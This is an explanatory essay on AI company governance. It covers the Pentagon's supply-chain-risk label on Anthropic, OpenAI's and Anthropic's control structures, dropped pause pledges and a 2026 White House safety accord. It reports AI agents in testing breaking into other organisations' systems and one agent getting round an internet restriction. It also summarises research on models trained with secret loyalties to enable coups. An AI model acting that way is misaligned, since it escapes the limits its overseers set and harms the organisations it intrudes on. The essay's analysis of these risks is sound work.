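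For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their military work. The rest of the government can still buy it, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. In December Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved US public-sector cybersecurity teams through a version of Amazon's cloud built for government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Booz Allen, a large government contractor, took part in the earlier pilot. One of its analysts used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the company said would previously have taken a bigger team several months.

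### What each side kept

Anthropic kept its model, both of its limits and most of its business. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars, a figure no court has confirmed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, however, that the company's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. The next day Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

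The Pentagon got its AI from other companies after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal within hours, and Google and xAI already had contracts. Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater". He had reasons to be harsh, because OpenAI was a competitor and had won the deal. Outsiders can't compare the two companies' protections without seeing how the military applies them.

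The military didn't replace Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed. Michael said that by November the military no longer used Claude for war.

This only partly fits the sceptics' argument. They listed takeover as one way a small organisation could lose control, but the government neither took over Anthropic nor forced it to change its terms. However, Anthropic wanted to prevent two uses of AI, and its refusal could only stop Claude from being used for them. To keep the military from getting a capable model for those purposes, every capable developer would have had to refuse.

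If four such developers each independently have an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 6 per cent. A developer that expects the others to accept also has less reason to give up the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but they did so in a personal capacity, and their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

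The government also had little need to compel a company it could replace. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone else, Hegseth would have had no equivalent supplier and might have found the Defense Production Act much more attractive. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat an organisation with the lead Yudkowsky hoped for. A large lead would strengthen the organisation's bargaining position, but it would also give the state a stronger reason to take the technology by force.

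Anthropic's Mythos model, which briefly had no public rival, gives some idea of how governments might act. Officials who called Anthropic a security risk still wanted to work with it on the model. In June, an export order shut down some versions. Neither the officials' interest nor the order amounts to a takeover, but the order shows that a state can control some of a developer's decisions without owning the company.

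### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, one of its senior fellows, accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but thought a company shouldn't let the military come to depend on its product while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

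The majority took a similar view of who should weigh the risks of a new technology, concluding that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must do so (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, the department had good reason to reject that arrangement, because a general can't plan an operation if he has to ask a supplier's permission.

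Companies also disagree with one another. If Anthropic can forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons, another supplier could refuse to help defend an ally it dislikes. People who support Anthropic's limits might not want another company's owner to have the same power.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it. He and Thayer both thought a company could decline the government's business, and Lin thought the government could choose its supplier. The harder question was whether officials could also stop other contractors from using the product in military work.

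A "lawful" use limit is also less secure than it sounds. The executive branch interprets many of the laws that govern it, often in secret, and Congress may take years to deal with a new technology. A company's limit can provide some protection in the meantime, but it lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and the public can't vote on it. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the ban would apply to every supplier, and the Pentagon couldn't escape it by changing contracts.

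### How a few people could seize power

The argument from elected authority assumes that elected leaders will stay accountable. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make this less certain. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, including soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group might no longer need their cooperation.

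Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing or blocking it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to 77 per cent. A smaller conspiracy would therefore be more dangerous, for the same reason that a small team is better at keeping secrets.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. For example, a president could replace soldiers with robots that obey only his orders. Someone could also give a model a secret loyalty during training, so that it behaves normally until the person it serves needs it. Or a few people with exclusive access to a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, designing weapons or planning could use it before anyone else can respond.

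Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, address some of these dangers. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government could use mass surveillance to find protest organisers before a crowd gathers. Amodei had warned in January of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". But the head of an AI company could also attempt a coup, and might be better placed than a president to build a secret loyalty into a model. Michael's fear of "hidden biases or backdoors" was reasonable in principle, although he had no evidence that Anthropic had put any in Claude.

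Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for both companies and governments. They say developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts. Independent auditors should check models for secret loyalties, and security teams should stop insiders from tampering with training. No small group should have sole access to the most powerful models, so legislators, courts and other watchdogs need capable AI of their own. Governments should also buy military AI from several developers.

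Suppose each developer's model has an independent 5 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that every military system is compromised. With four, the chance that at least one supplier's model is compromised rises to about 19 per cent, but the chance that all four are compromised is less than one in 100,000. A single disloyal model would control only part of the armed forces, and the other models might help to stop it. This protection would be much weaker if the developers had all trained their models on the same poisoned data.

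The argument is about AI systems that don't yet exist. AI can't replace an army or a civil service today, and a would-be dictator would have to install a lot of it before it could. Installing it would probably take years, during which people could notice and object. But some safeguards have to come early, because a legislature may be unable to order changes once an army has bought thousands of machines that obey a single person.

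Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal that military AI should obey the law would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position, because the AI would sometimes have to refuse orders. A soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, and a court can later decide whether he was right. A model that does the same might stop a coup, or it might mistake a legal order for an illegal one and refuse it in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon and a cautious developer could agree that AI should follow the law but disagree about who interprets it when there is no time to ask a judge.

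## Whether raising money costs an organisation its independence

Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon because it had revenue from other customers. It had attracted those customers with models that it built using investors' money and other companies' computers, so it may have become dependent on those investors and companies instead.

An organisation that doesn't raise large sums can't train frontier models, so it has little say in how others build them. But raising the money means dealing with investors who want a return, employees whose shares may make them rich, and suppliers who expect payment. Any of these people may resist the founders' rules if the rules become expensive.

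### OpenAI as a charity

Nobody owned OpenAI when it began as a non-profit in 2015. Its directors ran it and chose their own successors. Donors had no votes, but they could stop giving. They gave about $130 million in total by OpenAI's later count, much less than the $1 billion in the founding announcement. Elon Musk contributed $38 million of it, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

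By 2017 OpenAI's leaders wanted far more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a company with Musk. That September, two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over general AI. The talks failed, and in early 2018 Musk backed a plan to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. He left the board when the others refused.

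In another email that December, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its resources and execution changed dramatically. He thought even several hundred million dollars would be too little, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. OpenAI published these emails while defending itself against Musk, so it probably chose ones that suited it. But his estimate of the cost was reasonable. Google's laboratory DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, more than ten times what OpenAI's non-profit spent.

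### A company with a limit on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could make money from it up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit.

Investors could not vote on who sat on the board, and they had agreed in advance that the mission came before their returns. Most directors were barred from holding a stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, the non-profit's board could overrule everybody else, including by dismissing the chief executive or refusing to release a profitable model.

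Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts Microsoft's total investment by 2023 at $13 billion. Microsoft also supplied the computers OpenAI used to train and run its models, and had a licence to use most of the technology. The licence excluded general AI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Microsoft had no seat on that board, but OpenAI could hardly operate without Microsoft's support.

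### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fortune reports that worries about safety were part of the reason. The directors gave few details and told Microsoft only shortly before they told the public.

Nobody had the legal power to reverse Altman's dismissal. But Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave. Sutskever signed it, though he had voted for the dismissal days earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The directors could keep control of OpenAI only by letting its staff leave for a company that already had the computers and a licence to the models. Within five days they took Altman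 back, and most of those who had dismissed him left the board.

Money was probably one reason for the employees' revolt. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the sale had collapsed. But they also liked Altman, and the board hadn't explained why he had to go. If the board had prepared its case and found a respected successor, it might have kept enough of them. The episode is better evidence that a board needs its staff's support than that investors always win.

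Some people think directors shouldn't have this much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent board could harm the owner, Unilever, and was hard to remove. Fried, who spoke to the magazine, called that arrangement "ill-considered". His objection applies to any structure that protects a mission from investors, because such a structure also protects directors who make bad decisions.

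### The restructuring of 2025

The limit on profits made it harder for OpenAI to raise the money it wanted next. When investors put in $6.6 billion in October 2024, they got the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank then agreed to provide up to $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if the change didn't happen by the end of 2025. The investors still had no votes, but OpenAI could now lose billions of dollars if it didn't make the change.

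OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have left the non-profit as a rich shareholder without control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can sue to protect a charity's purpose. That October, it completed a revised plan that turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

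The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors held the rest. Shareholders' profits are no longer capped. But the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, however few shares it owns. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model. The attorneys general made OpenAI agree that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions.

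The foundation therefore kept more power than investors had wanted it to have. It may be reluctant to use that power, because the two boards began with almost the same members, who would have to overrule themselves. Its wealth also depends on the company's share price, so blocking an important model would reduce the money it had for charitable work. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports testimony that the for-profit had generated about $200 billion in value for the non-profit.

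SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* points out that a charitable trust also controls the Hershey Company. The trust has done so for about a century, so a charity can own a large business without losing it to investors. But Hershey doesn't have to keep raising enormous sums to stay in business. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon, which also sells computing, and $30 billion from Nvidia, which also sells chips.

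### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders "stole a charity". He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. OpenAI replied that he had never made his donations on condition that it stay a non-profit. Its lawyers said that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, and had left when he couldn't control it.

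On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to claim that OpenAI had broken its charitable duties, and the jury thought he had known enough to sue by 2021. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. According to Tom's Hardware, the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

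Even Musk, a rich donor with a competing company and plenty of lawyers, couldn't get the court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Other people who care about a charity's founding promises will usually have to rely on a state attorney general to enforce them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and chose a different structure. Anthropic has been a company with investors from the start and is also a public benefit corporation. Willison found that its 2021 founding documents committed it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The wording is now "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives people outside the company little power, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with large enough holdings sue to enforce it.

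The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, was supposed to be the main protection. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, explains that the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority is four of the seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can choose directors who will.

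Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that big investors such as Amazon and Google might use this to remove an inconvenient trust. Anthropic has since given its founders more power. Before the company went public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, partly to protect them from outside shareholders.

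The seven founders now control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder on these matters. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven together own only about a tenth of the company.

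Employees have another class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders and staff could defeat the trust by voting if its directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the company disagreed. They would not have to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 after its board dismissed Sam Altman.

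| Organisation and period | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 to 2019 | The existing directors | Nobody formally, though donors could stop giving |
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | The non-profit's existing directors | Nobody formally, though staff and Microsoft forced them to back down in 2023 |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, which can remove them and whose safety committee can stop a release |
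| Anthropic, since November 2026 | The trust chooses four, and the founders have the deciding vote on three | The trust can remove its four, but founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz's reading) |

Anthropic's arrangement protects its mission well from investors as long as the founders still believe in that mission, but it gives much less protection from the founders themselves. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, so it might not object to a risk the founders had accepted. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That weakens their personal reason to put profit first, though a lower share price would still leave less for their charities.

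The trust should become more important as founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the directors will serve three-year terms and come up for election in three groups, so a hostile investor couldn't replace them all at once. Until then, the president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors for that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

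### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock privately. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, the most any company has raised when going public. The new shareholders get one vote per share but can't outvote either the founders or the trust.

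Anthropic also warned its shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Shareholders who bought after reading this would find it hard to complain that a delay for safety reasons had surprised them.

Suppliers may limit Anthropic's freedom more than shareholders do. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895 billion, mostly on computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at the same pace. If it stopped selling its newest models, it would still owe the money, unless its contracts let it cancel or it could resell the computing.

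Several of those suppliers are also investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal in which Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Both companies bought more shares in the private sale of November 2026, as did Google and the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom and TSMC. Anthropic issues a class of non-voting shares mainly for partners like these, but a supplier can still have influence without a vote if its customer can't easily replace it.

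Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so sales had paid for most of what it had spent. It could survive a pause of several months without raising more money. But even after the share sale, its cash would cover only about a quarter of its commitments, and it will have to keep growing to pay for the rest. OpenAI is in a similar position, with $1.15 trillion of long-term infrastructure commitments.

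Employees also have new reasons to care about growth. Those who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. They can now check how a rumour of a pause has affected their savings, which OpenAI's staff couldn't do in 2023.

### The pledge to pause

A company can also try to bind itself with a written policy. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on this history, cites a critic who claimed that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

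Anthropic could change its policy whenever its board agreed, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

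The new condition may almost never apply. OpenAI caught up with Google's best model in 23 days, and matched much of what was special about Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 16 days. If a significant lead means even three months, the leading companies have rarely had one over each other.

Investors alone do not explain the change. Anthropic made it months before selling shares to the public, and its argument about careless rivals would also apply to a charity in the same race. But Anthropic was in that race because it had raised enough money to compete. When it made the promise in 2023, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion and had much less to lose by keeping it.

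### The pauses of 2026

What these companies did between July and September 2026 suggests that money has not completely taken them over. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training for models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

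According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test. On 31 August Anthropic said it had stopped its external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again after 20 September, when an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. This time it said it would pause other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools until it was confident that it had better safeguards. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits people had set for it.

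These decisions have drawbacks. If capability doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks ends up about 8 per cent behind where it would have been. Withholding a finished model is a bigger loss, because the company has already paid to train it. Investors evidently didn't prevent either decision.

But the pauses were a fairly easy test of the companies' independence. Their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so carrying on as before could have brought lawsuits, new laws and angry customers. Even an executive who cared only about profit might have stopped for a few weeks. Both companies also kept selling their existing models. At Anthropic's October run rate, stopping sales as well would have cost about $1.6 billion a week. We don't yet know whether either company would accept losses like that over a danger that hadn't already caused it public embarrassment.

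### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, companies to coordinate how fast they improved their models, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed with the general aim and made the same promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

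Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down unilaterally. He also finds that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company can sincerely call for a slower race while promising investors that it will go faster, because it can prefer that everybody slow down and still think that slowing down alone is the worst choice it could make.

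A simple game shows why. Two companies each choose whether to slow down, and each gets a score from 0 to 4 based on the result. The first number in each cell is Company A's score.

| | B slows down | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A keeps going | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both end up with 1, although they could both have had 3 if both had slowed down.

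Evaluators can change this by making it harder to cheat unnoticed. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, and each will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does. If the chance of getting caught is q, it can expect 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worth less than complying once q is more than one-third. The evaluators would not have to catch every violation for the agreement to hold.

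The scores are only illustrations, and they assume that the race is worth winning. Someone who thinks that either company's AI may kill everybody would give continuing a much lower score, and might slow down even if the other company did not. The companies' argument therefore depends on their belief that the world is safer with them near the front. They held that belief when they were founded, but it is now also worth a great deal of money to them, so outsiders have reason to examine it more sceptically.

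The companies can't easily make such an agreement by themselves. American competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce, so they might need the government's permission to coordinate. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't slow Chinese ones, whose models are only months behind.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included no request that the companies slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

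The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes watching for dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and making sure that models don't hack into systems by themselves. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator must each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

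The two-page accord sets no limit on how powerful a model may be and lists no danger that would require a company to stop. It creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now, a company that ignored the accord would risk only its reputation and the president's anger.

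Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the models, though the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore pass audits that used very different tests. An auditor who depends on a company for work may also hesitate to criticise it.

Some of this was already in place at OpenAI, which had a safety committee that could stop a release, and at Anthropic, which had a safety and risk committee on its board. The accord may do more to change companies such as xAI, where fewer people can say no to the founder. If the companies ever agreed to slow down, the accord's auditors could also help, since they would already be inside the companies and might notice who was breaking the agreement.
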